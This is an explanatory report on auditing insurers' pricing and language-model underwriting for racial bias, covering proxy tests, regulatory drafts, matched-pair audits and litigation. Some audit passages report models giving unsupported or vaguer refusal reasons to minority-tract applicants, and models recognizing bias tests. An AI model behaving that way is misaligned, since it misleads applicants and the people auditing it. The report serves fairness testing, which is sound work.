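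E[P | X, A = a] = E[P | X, A = b]

An auditor usually tests this by fitting P = μ + βA + γX + ε, where X is the set of legitimate factors and β is the gap they leave unexplained. This measures disparate impact after allowing for risk, but it does not identify which variable caused the gap. The result depends heavily on which factors X includes. An insurer can explain away almost any gap if X may include every factor it uses, but it must charge every group the same average price if X may include none.

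The proxy test examines one suspect variable, W, and compares its coefficient with and without the protected trait in the regression:

Without the trait: P = μ + φW + γX + ε

With the trait: P = μ′ + φ′W + κA + γ′X + ε′

The shift, φ − φ′, is supposed to measure how much of W's apparent effect is due to A. It represents proxy discrimination in the sense that does not require intent.

The test works as intended only if P is the right quantity. Prince and Schwarcz proposed adding the trait to a model that predicts losses, whereas Colorado's draft adds it to a model of the insurer's own decisions. In the earlier moving-house example, a regression of claims on moving gives a coefficient of $200, which correctly falls to zero when the analyst adds the driver's group. A regression of premiums on moving gives the $250 surcharge, and adding the group does not change it, because the insurer's formula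 does not use the group. The draft's method would therefore miss the clearest case of proxy discrimination.

With premiums, the coefficient shifts only when the regression fails to reproduce the insurer's formula, such as by leaving out a factor or adding together effects that the insurer multiplies. The draft treats any shift as unfair, so it penalizes insurers for an imperfect regression, and the regulator learns little about proxies.

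Huang and Hooker tried both tests on 2017 quotes from 34 Illinois auto insurers, which the news organization ProPublica had collected. Each quote was for the same 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents, in one of 923 ZIP codes. The researchers controlled only for the state's measure of average losses in the ZIP code and whether it was in Chicago. All 34 insurers failed conditional demographic parity, charging $34 to $158 more a year in ZIP codes where at least half the residents were not white than in other ZIP codes with comparable risk.

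That verdict depends on the threshold. To pass, an insurer had to keep the gap within $18.51, which was 5 percent of the average premium, and the ratio of prices within limits derived from the common 0.80 standard. The insurer with the smallest gap charged 9 percent more in minority areas. It met the ratio standard and failed only because of the dollar limit.

The result of the proxy test depended heavily on the choice of statistical formula. Ordinary standard errors treat whatever a regression cannot explain as random noise, but a pricing formula gives the same driver the same quote every time. The usual proxy test also treats its two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. Huang and Hooker found that this overstated the uncertainty about twelvefold. No insurer had a statistically significant shift under the usual formula, but all 34 did under theirs, and 16 also exceeded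 their minimum shift of 10 percent.

These results are better evidence about the formulas than about the insurers. The study has no data on individual drivers' race, and insurers objected that the state's loss figures are a poor substitute for their own. Huang and Hooker tested the state's loss measure as a proxy, but it may have stood in for other territorial differences in the insurers' prices.

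### What the tests found in two portfolios

The most thorough test of a proxy in American insurance is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007). Congress had asked the FTC whether these scores worked as a proxy for race. Five auto insurers supplied data on policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. The FTC obtained race and ethnicity from Social Security Administration records, though it had to estimate some of them, and modeled claims instead of premiums.

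Using the scores raised the average predicted risk of African Americans by 10 percent and of Hispanics by 4.2 percent. When the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighborhood income to the models, the increases fell to 8.9 and 3.5 percent. The FTC attributed the differences of 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points to the scores acting as a proxy. The scores also predicted claims within each racial group, so they were not only a proxy.

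The size of the proxy effect varied by type of cover. The FTC found none for damage to other people's property. For theft, vandalism and similar losses, drivers in the lowest tenth of scores appeared 1.95 times as risky as those in the highest tenth without the controls and 1.74 times with them. The FTC warned that this last result might reflect poor data on where thefts happen.

Credit scores therefore did fairly well on the proxy test. But they still raised predicted risk much more for African Americans than for other groups, and the FTC could not build an alternative score that predicted risk as well with a smaller racial gap. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) published objections from advocates, one of whom accused the FTC of downplaying "its own findings about the racial impact". The two sides mostly disagreed about which finding mattered. On this evidence, a state that bans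 proxies could accept these scores, but a state that requires insurers to reduce disparate impact might not.

More recently, the District of Columbia's insurance department, DISB, examined premiums using data from 23 auto insurers for 2019 to 2021 (DISB, 2024). An auditing firm, ORCAA, used BIFSG to label each driver with the most likely race. DISB's *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* reports average annual premiums of $705 for white drivers and $1,031 for Black drivers on policies with one car and one driver. Controlling for factors such as age, driving record, coverage limits and the car's age reduced the $326 gap only to $271.

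DISB chose these controls, which it called "allowed factors", by asking whether each was plausibly connected to losses or unlikely to correlate strongly with race. It did not collect credit scores or data on discounts for homeowners, so it could not tell how much of the remaining gap these explained. It also set no threshold for an acceptable gap.

For policies with usable claims data, Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much in premiums as white drivers but had 2.38 times the losses. White drivers paid $2.77 in premiums for every dollar of losses, compared with $1.68 for Black drivers. On average, Black drivers paid $314 more in premiums and had $355 more in losses.

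According to Carrier Management (2024), the industry said the study confirmed that auto pricing was not unfairly discriminatory, while the Consumer Federation of America's *Comments on Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Auto Insurance Report* (2024) found "clear evidence of unintentional bias" in the draft version. The loss figures are strong evidence that insurers did not overcharge Black drivers as a group relative to their claims. They don't rule out proxy discrimination, because DISB never tested whether individual factors kept their predictive power within racial groups.

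### The actuaries' comments on Colorado's draft

The Division took comments on its draft until October 26, 2023, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). In a comment written on the last day, the American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported the state's aim but criticized the design of the tests.

The American Academy of Actuaries' most serious objection was to the variable test. Regression coefficients usually change whenever an analyst adds a variable, so a rule against any difference would fail variables for trivial reasons. A minimum shift, such as Huang and Hooker's 10 percent, would solve that problem, but they acknowledge that the number is a judgment. When the life insurers' association, the ACLI, proposed an alternative draft, the Academy (2024) suggested that the test should identify variables that "materially" contribute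 to a disparity. That is sensible, but without a number each insurer would decide what was material. Even with a minimum shift, the draft would still test decisions instead of losses.

The Academy also pointed out that p-values depend on sample size. A very large insurer will find that almost any gap is statistically significant. The draft's five-point threshold partly addresses this, since a significant gap of one point requires no further action. The draft doesn't address the opposite problem, that a small insurer's large gap may not be significant. If the insurer in the worked example had only 500 white and 100 Black applicants, with the same approval rates, the standard error would be 4.7 points and the p-value about 0.13, so the insurer would stop testing despite the same seven-point gap.

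Huang and Hooker would make the insurer show that its gap is within the permitted limit. An insurer passes only if the whole range of plausible values lies inside the limit, and if the range is too wide to tell, the result is "insufficient information". This is fairer to consumers than treating a small sample as a pass, but a fraternal society with 80 Hispanic applicants might never get any other result. It could combine several years of data, as the draft already requires, or a regulator could pool data from several insurers, though pooling would show only whether there was a gap, not which company caused it.

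In 2024 the Academy doubted that life insurers receive enough applications from Colorado to produce reliable test results, particularly if they test each product separately. An insurer that uses the same model nationwide could include applicants from other states in the test.

The Academy had asked for that separation because the draft's categories combine products with different prices and medical requirements. The "permanent" category, for example, includes both whole life and universal life. If one racial group buys more of the expensive product, a comparison across the category may show a gap even if the insurer treats all buyers of the same product alike. Separating the products removes this problem but makes the samples smaller.

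The Academy also noticed that the controls omit health history. If more Black applicants have untreated high blood pressure, a life insurer could refuse more of them for a medical reason that the draft does not let it control for at this stage. The approval test is only a screen, but an insurer that fails it for legitimate medical reasons then faces the variable test, which almost any external variable can fail. It would be better to allow controls for recorded diagnoses and measurements and to report the approval gap with and without them, so that a regulator can see how much of the gap they explain.

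The letter also noted that different versions of BIFSG can lead to different conclusions, depending, for example, on whether they use 2010 or 2020 census data, or whether they give each person one race label or a probability for each race. The regulator could prescribe one version, which would make insurers' results comparable but build that version's errors into all of them. The Academy later supported letting insurers use several methods. Allowing several is better if insurers must report all the results, since otherwise they could report only the version with the smallest gap between racial groups.

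### Adapting the tests to a language model

The approval test needs only a decision and an estimated race for each applicant, so an insurer can use it on a language model without knowing how the model works. The insurer should test its final decisions to see what happened to applicants after any corrections by underwriters, and test the model's recommendations to see what the model contributed.

An insurer should keep the model version, prompt, settings and retrieved documents fixed during a test and record them with the results. Suppose the vendor updates the model on July 1, and the racial gap in refusals rises from two percentage points to twelve. If each group's applications are split evenly between the two halves of the year, an annual test will show a gap of seven points, which describes neither version. The insurer can instead run a fixed system on stored applications from the past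 few years. It should keep estimated race in a separate file that is never given to the model.

The insurer then has to code the model's text as decisions. "Decline" is easy to code, but "postpone until we receive a cardiologist's report" is neither an approval nor a denial. If Black applicants get these requests more often and some of them give up, a test that leaves out unfinished applications will miss the harm. The insurer should treat requests for more reports as a separate outcome and write its coding rules before it looks at race. Two people who cannot see the applicants' names could independently code a sample to check that the rules work. Limiting the model's output to a fixed list of outcomes is simpler, but the added instruction could change the recommendations, so the insurer should test the version of the prompt it actually uses.

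As in the removal check, the insurer should run each file several times. Ten runs on 6,000 files produce 60,000 answers but describe only 6,000 people. In the worked example, an analyst who treated each answer as a separate applicant would calculate a standard error of about 0.5 points instead of the correct 1.5. The analyst should instead calculate each applicant's refusal rate over the ten runs and then compare the group averages. Huang and Hooker's formulas assume that the same file always gets the same price, so they don't apply directly to a single random answer.

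Colorado's draft requires a test once a year, which is not often enough for a model that its vendor may update every few months. The insurer should retest after any change to the model, the prompt or the sources it reads, and use the same stored files each time. Any change in the gap beyond random variation then comes from the system, not from a different mix of applicants. The insurer should also add recent files regularly, because physicians' notes and the mix of applicants can change over time.

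### Why regression on variables breaks down with prose

If the language model fails the approval test, Colorado's draft requires the insurer to put all the model's variables into a regression. A language model has no list of variables, so the insurer must first decide what counts as one in a forty-page file.

It could have staff or another model extract facts into columns, such as the number of missed appointments or the date of a court judgment. But like the simpler formula that imitates a model's decisions, the regression would miss the divorce remark unless someone had made a column for it. A missed appointment also has no fixed effect, because the model may give it no weight if the next line records that the clinic was closed, and a lot of weight if it follows a remark about drinking.

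Using the model's phrases as control variables is worse. Suppose the model writes "unstable circumstances" about 20 percent of Black applicants and 10 percent of white applicants with similar records, and recommends refusing everyone it describes that way. A regression that controls for the phrase will show no racial gap, because the phrase accounts for all the refusals. The control hides the bias in how the model assigned the phrase. For the same reason, an insurer testing conditional demographic parity should control for facts in the original records, not the model's assessments of them.

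With embeddings, the insurer does not have to choose facts. But an embedding may have more than a thousand numbers, about as many as there are Black applicants in the worked example, and a regression with so many variables gives unstable coefficients. The insurer also could not tell from a shift in one coefficient what to remove from the file.

BIFSG causes a further difficulty when the model reads names and addresses, because the race estimate that the insurer adds to the regression comes from the same information. If the model treats one neighborhood as a sign of an unstable life, the estimated race variable will pick up part of that effect even if the model responds to nothing else about race. The regression can't reliably separate the neighborhood's effect from any other response to race. To find out which matters, the insurer has to change the file, for example with matched-pair tests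 that replace only the name.

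## Testing a language model by changing the applicant's file

In a matched-pair test, an insurer gives a model two files that differ in only one cue to a protected trait, such as the applicant's name, and compares its decisions. The insurer picks the cue, so it doesn't need to know or estimate anyone's race. Health and driving record are the same in both files, so they cannot explain different decisions. But the insurer has to know which cues to change, and many details in a file can indicate a protected trait.

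### How prose reveals a trait without naming it

BIFSG uses names and addresses, but ordinary prose contains other cues. A job at a Korean-language newspaper suggests an employee's ethnic origin. A note that a telephone interpreter joined an appointment suggests the patient's language background. The grammar of a claimant's account of a burst pipe may also suggest the claimant's language background. Blier-Wong warns that the wording of a claim note can also reveal socioeconomic circumstances.

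A physician's tone is harder to notice. "Reports taking her tablets" and "claims to take her tablets" record the same statement, but the second suggests the physician doubts it. If physicians write "claims" more often about Black patients, a model that responds to the verb will treat Black applicants worse even if the file contains no name or address. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes an earlier audit of emergency triage in which stigmatizing language made models recommend less aggressive treatment.

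Studies of language models in emergency care disagree about which patient details affect the models' decisions. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) summarizes work by Omar and colleagues, who wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases and gave them to nine models. The models' recommendations differed by race, housing status, income and LGBTQIA+ identity, without medical justification. But Young and Matthews cite another audit, based on patients' actual outcomes, that found harmful changes in priority after mentions of psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use, and none after changes to race, language or insurance status. A life insurer should therefore test details about housing and mental health even if changing the applicant's name has no effect.

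An insurer that converts text into embeddings can check what information the numbers still contain. Blier-Wong suggests trying to predict a recorded trait, such as language background, from the embedding alone, from the insurer's other data alone, and from both together. If the combination predicts the trait best, the embedding has added information about it. A better predictor might find information that this test misses, and a successful prediction doesn't prove that the trait affects anyone's premium.

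### Studies of dialect and writing style

Sociolinguists have long played people recordings of different dialects and asked them to judge the speakers. In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues adapted this method to language models. They found that models linked tweets in African American English with more negative traits, such as laziness, than tweets in Standard American English. Making the models larger and training them on human feedback did not solve the problem.

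Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested three newer models on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intended meaning. The models scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and aggression, and generally rated the African American English version worse. Showing the models both versions together widened the gap, as did naming the dialects. An insurer makes the same kind of comparison when it has a model rank ten claimants' statements for fraud investigation. But the study measured ratings of tweets, and a model could show this bias in its ratings without it affecting a claim.

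Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, came closer to real decisions. They added a factual question to the end of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots, then compared the answers by the person's background. Llama 3 answered Black and white users differently on slightly under half of the medical questions. It was more likely to advise Black users to seek medical attention, so the difference did not always disadvantage them. The models also recommended lower salaries for non-white applicants than for white applicants with the same qualifications.

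These figures probably overstate how often style changes an answer. Kearney and colleagues chose the medical and legal questions that each model was least certain about. The conversations differed in topic as well as style, so topic may explain some of the effect.

### The mortgage audit of November 2026

In their mortgage audit, Agarwal and colleagues tested a neighborhood cue on real applications. They used applications from 2023 that lenders had refused in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. Each came from a census tract, a small statistical area, where at least half the residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic, or at least 30 percent were Asian.

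For each application, the researchers found a tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar income relative to that area, where at least 70 percent of residents were white. They then wrote a second version of the application, changing only the two lines that gave the tract's relative income and its percentage of minority residents. The applicant's income, loan amount, debts and loan-to-value ratio stayed the same. This produced 8,373 pairs comparing white tracts with Black tracts (2,183 pairs), Hispanic tracts (3,744) and Asian tracts (2,446).

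Four small models with published weights, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, evaluated both versions separately under four sets of instructions, for 267,936 evaluations in all. One set was a baseline. The others told the model to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to ignore neighborhood demographics, or to act as a fair lending examiner. The table gives the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points, across the 15 combinations of state and group. A positive number means the model refused the minority-tract version more often.

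| Instructions | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Obey the Act | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore demographics | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

At baseline, Llama-3.1-8B had a statistically significant gap in all 15 combinations. In New York, it refused 54.7 percent of the versions with a Hispanic tract and 34.0 percent of those with a white tract. The finance model had significant gaps in 13 combinations, Qwen in 11 and Mistral in two. Telling Llama to ignore demographics roughly halved its gap, but telling it to act as an examiner widened the gap. No instruction reduced the gap in all four models.

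The models also had to choose reasons from the nine codes that American lenders report. To compare the reasons fairly, the researchers used only pairs in which a model had refused both versions. For Hispanic tracts in New York, Mistral refused 20.9 percent of applications in each version, so a test of decisions alone would have found no difference there. But it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for refusing the minority-tract version and 2.56 for the white-tract version. It used the code "Other" in 51.3 percent of the minority-tract refusals and 7.7 percent of the white-tract ones.

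Collateral appeared as a reason in 39.7 percent of Llama's refusals for minority tracts in the same group and 25.4 percent of its refusals for white tracts, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical. The finance model's unsupported references to credit history were more common for minority tracts in seven of the 15 combinations. The real lender had not given most of the extra reasons.

The anti-bias instructions made some of the reasons worse. When told to obey the Act, Qwen gave applicants from Black tracts in Illinois fewer reasons than before, but it used "Other" in 68.1 percent of their refusals, compared with 41.7 percent for the white-tract versions. Applicants can do very little about "Other" because it gives them no specific reason to dispute. Llama began to cite credit history more often for minority tracts under all three instructions.

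### What carries over to insurance

These tests do not show how large the gaps would be with real applicants' files. The test files stated the minority percentage as a number, which is a much more explicit cue than an address. They also lacked credit scores and employment history, so the models may have relied more on the information that remained. The researchers tested no large commercial model, and they wrapped their prompts in a chat format that three of the models were not trained on, which may have weakened the anti-bias instructions.

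In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested larger models with a subtler cue, the applicant's name. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other recent models. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a difference by race or gender after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap in positive decisions between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points. The differences in cues, models or files could each explain why the mortgage audit found so much more disparity, but neither study can separate their effects.

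The mortgage audit's method carries over well to insurance. The audit used real files, changed the cue to the applicant's group, and compared the model's reasons as well as its decisions. An insurer whose model refuses two groups equally often could still send one of them vaguer letters, which would matter under the state laws that require specific reasons.

Nobody appears to have published a matched-pair audit of a language model's underwriting or claims decisions. *Design, Results and Industry Implications of the World's First Insurance Large Language* (2025) reports "biased" underwriting and claims decisions, but there "biased" means that models applied business rules poorly, not that they treated groups differently.

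The closest test is in *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, where Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026) described French motor policies in words, converted the descriptions into embeddings and used those to predict claims. They then tested the effect of adding a line to each of 100,000 descriptions. "Race: Black" raised the average predicted claim frequency by 12.8 percent and "Race: White" by 14.6 percent. But "Favourite colour: blue" raised it by 16.1 percent, and a line giving the policyholder's height raised it by 20.9 percent. The system was reacting to any unfamiliar line, which an auditor who hadn't tested the two irrelevant lines could easily have mistaken for a response to race.

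Anterior, which sells prior authorization software, tested its own system on 7,166 real requests. The system uses language models and either recommends approval or passes the request to a human. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions. The two differed in 6.7 percent of non-white patients' cases and 7.3 percent of white patients' cases. Selvaraj and colleagues rightly call the result for race inconclusive, because only 920 files recorded race, which gave the study about a 50 percent chance of detecting a real difference of five percentage points. The study also compares different patients, so it cannot show whether a cue changed any decision, and if the nurses shared the system's bias, comparing the system with them would not reveal it.

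### Building the pairs

An insurer could start with a few thousand past applications, including many close cases, since a cue rarely changes an obvious decision. It would then choose cues and write two versions of each file. The main difficulty is changing the cue without changing the risk.

| Cue | Example of the edit | Risk information that might change |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Claire Olson or Latoya Jefferson | None, if email addresses and relatives' names still match |
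| Dialect | The applicant's answers in Standard or African American English | The meaning of an answer |
| Neighborhood | Two addresses with different racial makeup | Crime, flooding, pollution or local death rates |
| Employer | The same job at two churches with different congregations | Pay or job security |
| Language background | An interpreter present or not mentioned | Whether the patient understood the physician |
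| Physician's tone | "Reports" or "claims" | The physician's genuine doubt |

The effect of neighborhood is especially hard to test. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) found that the names of Chicago neighborhoods strongly affected models' safety ratings, but that the ratings also tracked recorded violent crime. After the researchers controlled for crime, neighborhood racial makeup had almost no effect in six of seven models. A homeowners insurer that swaps two addresses may therefore be testing whether its model responds to burglary risk, so it should choose addresses with similar loss records and different racial makeup.

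Two underwriters who don't know the purpose of the test can check a sample of each version for differences in risk. The insurer can also extract the medical facts from both versions and confirm that they match. It should use several names for each group, because a single name might suggest age or wealth as well as race.

Every test also needs edits whose correct effect is known. Changing the applicant's hobby from chess to gardening should not affect the decision, while changing non-smoker to smoker should affect it a lot. If changing the hobby matters as much as changing the name, the insurer has found that the system is unstable but has no evidence of racial bias. If changing the smoking status has no effect, the test may be too weak to find anything.

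### Running the test and comparing the results

The insurer should send each version separately through the system it actually uses, with the same prompt and settings. It should also run the unchanged file more than once to measure how often the answer varies when the file doesn't. Without that measurement, an insurer that sees 5 percent of decisions change with the name might attribute random variation to the name. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7 percent of repeated runs, ranging from 2.2 percent for decisions about intensive care to 17.9 percent for cautions about controlled drugs.

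After comparing the decisions, the insurer should compare the prices offered to applicants accepted under both versions of their file. For applicants refused under both, it should compare how many reasons were given, how specific they are and whether the file supports them. To test its underwriters as well, it could randomly assign the two versions to different underwriters.

The insurer should keep the pairs and, as with the statistical tests, rerun them after any change to the system. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of seven models, argues that a fixed set of test files makes it possible to check each new model within a day. That audit found small preferences for doctors with female or minority names, so an insurer should look for gaps in both directions. Regular retests are also sensible when nothing seems to have changed, because, as Blier-Wong notes, a vendor can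 alter how much computation a model uses for reasoning without changing the version name customers see.

Results from one setup are weak evidence about another. In their study of pain treatment, Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models and found no difference by race or sex that remained significant after correction. But the share of responses that gave the same reference patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6 to 93 percent across configurations.

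### A worked example with 2,000 pairs

In a hypothetical test, a life insurer makes two versions of each of 2,000 applications, one with a name common among white Americans (cue A) and one with a name common among Black Americans (cue B).

| | Refused with cue B | Accepted with cue B |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused with cue A** | 170 | 30 |
| **Accepted with cue A** | 60 | 1,740 |

The model refuses 200 applications (10 percent) with cue A and 230 (11.5 percent) with cue B, a gap of 1.5 percentage points.

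McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 1,910 pairs in which both versions got the same decision. Of the other 90 pairs, the model refused 60 only with cue B and 30 only with cue A. If the cue made no difference, chance would split them about evenly, 45 and 45. The test measures how far the result is from an even split:

(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 900 ÷ 90 = 10

Chance alone would produce a value of 10 or more about once in 600 tests, or 0.17 percent of the time. The true gap could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.4 points. If the insurer tested 20 cues at the usual 5 percent cut-off, it could expect about one false alarm, so it should use a stricter cut-off. Dividing 5 percent by 20 gives 0.25 percent, and this result would still fall below that.

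The gap is well below the five-point threshold in Colorado's draft, but that threshold is for comparing different people, whose health may differ and whose race the insurer has only estimated. This test compares each application with an edited copy of itself. If the edit changed only the name, the model responded to the name, and neither medical risk nor errors in estimated race can explain the gap.

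Pairing also makes the test much more sensitive. If the insurer had instead compared 2,000 applicants who had cue A with 2,000 other applicants who had cue B, and found the same two refusal rates, the p-value would have been about 0.13, too high to rule out chance.

Even a small gap can affect many people. If 20,000 applicants a year had names like cue B and resembled those in the test, the model would refuse about 300 more of them than if they had names like cue A. The insurer could not identify those 300, because some of the 60 refusals were probably random. Whether the result breaks the law depends on the state. NCOIL's definition of proxy discrimination requires intent, but an insurer that kept using the model after seeing this table would find it harder to deny that it knew about the problem.

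### Measuring how strongly a feature reveals a group

Matched pairs show whether a model responds to a cue. A different method measures what Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, calls proxy capacity, which is how well someone could work out a protected trait from one feature, such as a postal code or an occupation.

Sharma looks for the value of a feature that reveals the most about the trait, instead of the feature's average correlation with it. Suppose 1 percent of files mention a Spanish interpreter, and nearly all of those applicants are Hispanic. The overall correlation will be weak because most Hispanic applicants don't need an interpreter, but a model can still use the phrase to single out the ones who do.

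The test flags a feature if, for any of its values, the share of people who belong to the group reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is the strength of evidence the insurer requires. With B set at 19, a value counts as a proxy if group members are at least 19 times as likely as other people to have it. T is then 3.8 ÷ 4.6, or about 83 percent, for a group that makes up 20 percent of applicants, and 37 percent for a group that makes up 3 percent. A fixed threshold of 83 percent would almost never flag a proxy for the smaller group.

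Sharma then tries to keep the useful part of a flagged feature. A second model learns a correction for each person from the unflagged features, and the insurer adds it to the original value. The method uses data on the protected trait during training but not when it scores a new applicant. In California census data, a low level of education revealed membership of one racial category. Removing education made an income prediction slightly less accurate. In three of the four settings for one version of the method, adjusting education instead of removing it avoided 51 to 89 percent of that accuracy loss and cut the highest group share from 29 percent to between 14 and 24 percent.

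The method has several gaps. It tests one feature at a time, so it misses features that reveal race only in combination. It also fails if an insurer uses BIFSG to test postal codes, because BIFSG estimates race partly from the address. A feature may also reveal a group without the model using it. Or it may predict losses for reasons unrelated to the group, a problem that Prince and Schwarcz's test addresses by checking whether a factor still predicts losses once race is in the model. Upstart, a lending company that has applied for patents on the method, employs Sharma and paid for the research.

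Sharma suggests extending the approach to language models. A classifier would estimate the protected trait from the whole text, and software would rewrite any text that revealed too much about it. Nobody has tested this on insurance files. Most medical notes reveal the patient's sex within a few lines, so the classifier might flag nearly every file.

### Redaction, rewriting and instructions

The simplest remedy is to delete the cues. A life underwriting model rarely needs an applicant's name, and removing it has almost no downside. But Young and Matthews cite research on nine models in which the prose of résumés still revealed identity after researchers had removed identifying details.

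Deleting more of the file can remove facts the underwriter needs. Suppose a physician wrote, "Did not take tablets in March. Instructions were in English and no interpreter was available." If software deletes the second sentence because it reveals language background, the applicant looks careless. Ancestry can matter in diagnosing sickle cell disease, and country of birth may explain a test for tuberculosis. Insurers should therefore remove names and exact addresses from the model's copy, keep medical explanations, and let a human reviewer see the original when a redacted passage could matter.

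Rewriting keeps more information but can change it. In African American English, "I been stopped smoking" can mean that the speaker quit a long time ago. If software turns this into "I have stopped smoking", the applicant may lose a cheaper rate for long-term non-smokers. Changing a physician's "the patient claims" to "the patient reports" removes a possible sign of bias, but also a warning if blood tests contradict the patient. Sharma notes that researchers have not thoroughly tested whether rewriting into Standard American English preserves meaning. An insurer would have to compare the facts in both versions and should keep the original.

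Telling the model to be fair is the easiest option and the least dependable. The mortgage audit found that such instructions sometimes widened the gap, and the hiring experiments described earlier found bias even with such an instruction. Kondapally and colleagues found that instructions reduced dialect bias in most cases, but the results varied between runs. They also retrained models to give both dialects the same scores. This reduced bias on some traits when a model read one tweet at a time, but not reliably when it compared two tweets.

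After any change, the insurer should run the same pairs through the system again. In the worked example, redacting the name should close the gap, because the two versions become identical. A harder check is to leave differences in dialect or tone in place and see whether the results still differ. The insurer should also confirm that smoking, missed prescriptions and other real risks still affect the model's output.

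### What matched pairs can miss

A test that changes just the applicant's name may miss a bias that appears only when several cues point to the same group. If a white applicant's file is given a Black-sounding name, the town, schools and physician stay the same. Changing all of them together would test for such a bias, but it would also make the applicant's risk more likely to change. The result can also depend on which cue for a group is used. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways.

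Models may also recognize a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names at once and later asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. They also ranked all four candidates equally every time, but they did the same when only a hobby differed, so the equal rankings could not show whether race affected their decisions. When the researchers hid the names among applications of varying quality, the models volunteered that explanation only 2 percent of the time. An insurer should therefore mix its test files with ordinary work and never show the model both versions together.

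A test covers only the cues that someone chose. An insurer that finds that its model doesn't respond to 20 cues has good evidence about those 20, but not about others. Arcuschin and colleagues' method of having a model propose factors can lengthen the list of cues, but nobody can list every phrase that might matter.

A model that ignores every racial cue can still produce unequal outcomes. Suppose it refuses anyone who has missed three appointments, and Black applicants miss more because fewer of them live near a clinic. Changing the name would never change a decision, so the matched-pair test would show no gap. The insurer would have to compare refusal rates by estimated race to find the difference, and would then need mortality data to learn whether three missed appointments justify a refusal.

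## What regulators and courts have enforced

As of early December 2026, no American regulator or court appears to have publicly penalized an insurer for discriminating with a language model or for giving a consumer reasons that a model invented. The leading lawsuits concern older software, and only one is about race.

### Action by state officials

In a 2025 article on Mondaq, the law firm Holland & Knight reported no significant enforcement of the NAIC's bulletin or of similar state rules. That still seems to be true, but states keep much of their examination work confidential, so an insurer could have dropped a model after an examiner's questions without the public hearing about it.

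Regulators have mostly issued more guidance and asked more questions. The Mississippi Insurance Department's July bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2026), takes the same approach as the NAIC's, and the Texas Department of Insurance also issued a bulletin in 2026. In November, California's department was asking insurers how they use AI and planning a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

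In an ordinary claims case in May 2026, the California Department of Insurance accused State Farm General of 432 violations over its handling of claims from the Eaton and Palisades fires (Mealey's, *California Department Of Insurance Accuses Insurer Of 432 Claims Handling Violations*, 2026). Among other things, the department alleged that the company missed the 15-day deadline to begin an investigation and the 40-day deadline to accept or deny a claim (California Department of Insurance, 2026).

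State Farm acknowledged some of the alleged violations but called them "unintentional oversights", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Officials*. If an administrative law judge upholds the findings, the company faces fines of up to $5,000 per violation, or $10,000 if it acted willfully, for a maximum of $2.16 million or $4.32 million across 432 violations. The allegations concern delays and poor investigations and do not involve AI.

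Fines per violation could add up quickly for an insurer that uses a language model, because one bad prompt can put the same false reason in thousands of letters. At $5,000 each, 2,000 letters would cost the insurer $10 million. But California's penalty statute lets the commissioner decide what counts as one act. It also treats inadvertent errors in issuing, amending or servicing policies as a single act, so an insurer would argue that the letters were all one mistake.

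State attorneys general have acted on related problems in privacy and lending. In January 2025, Texas sued Allstate, accusing it of collecting data on drivers' movements through phone apps without proper consent. That July, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that included racial disparities from its AI underwriting.

### Three lawsuits over automated claims decisions

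The leading private cases all concern claims or requests for care from people who already had coverage.

| Case | Tool | Main surviving claim | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskey v. State Farm (2022) | Software that screens home insurance claims for fraud | Race discrimination under the Fair Housing Act | Discovery, February 2026 |
| Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth (2023) | nH Predict, used in decisions about nursing facility care | Breach of contract | Plaintiffs' expert disclosures due October 2026 |
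| Kisting-Leung v. Cigna (2023) | PxDx, which checks whether a procedure matches a diagnosis | Breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition | Class certification briefs due from October 2026, trial set for November 2027 |

None of these tools is known to be a language model. UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in 2019. PxDx compares claims with preset criteria, and Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

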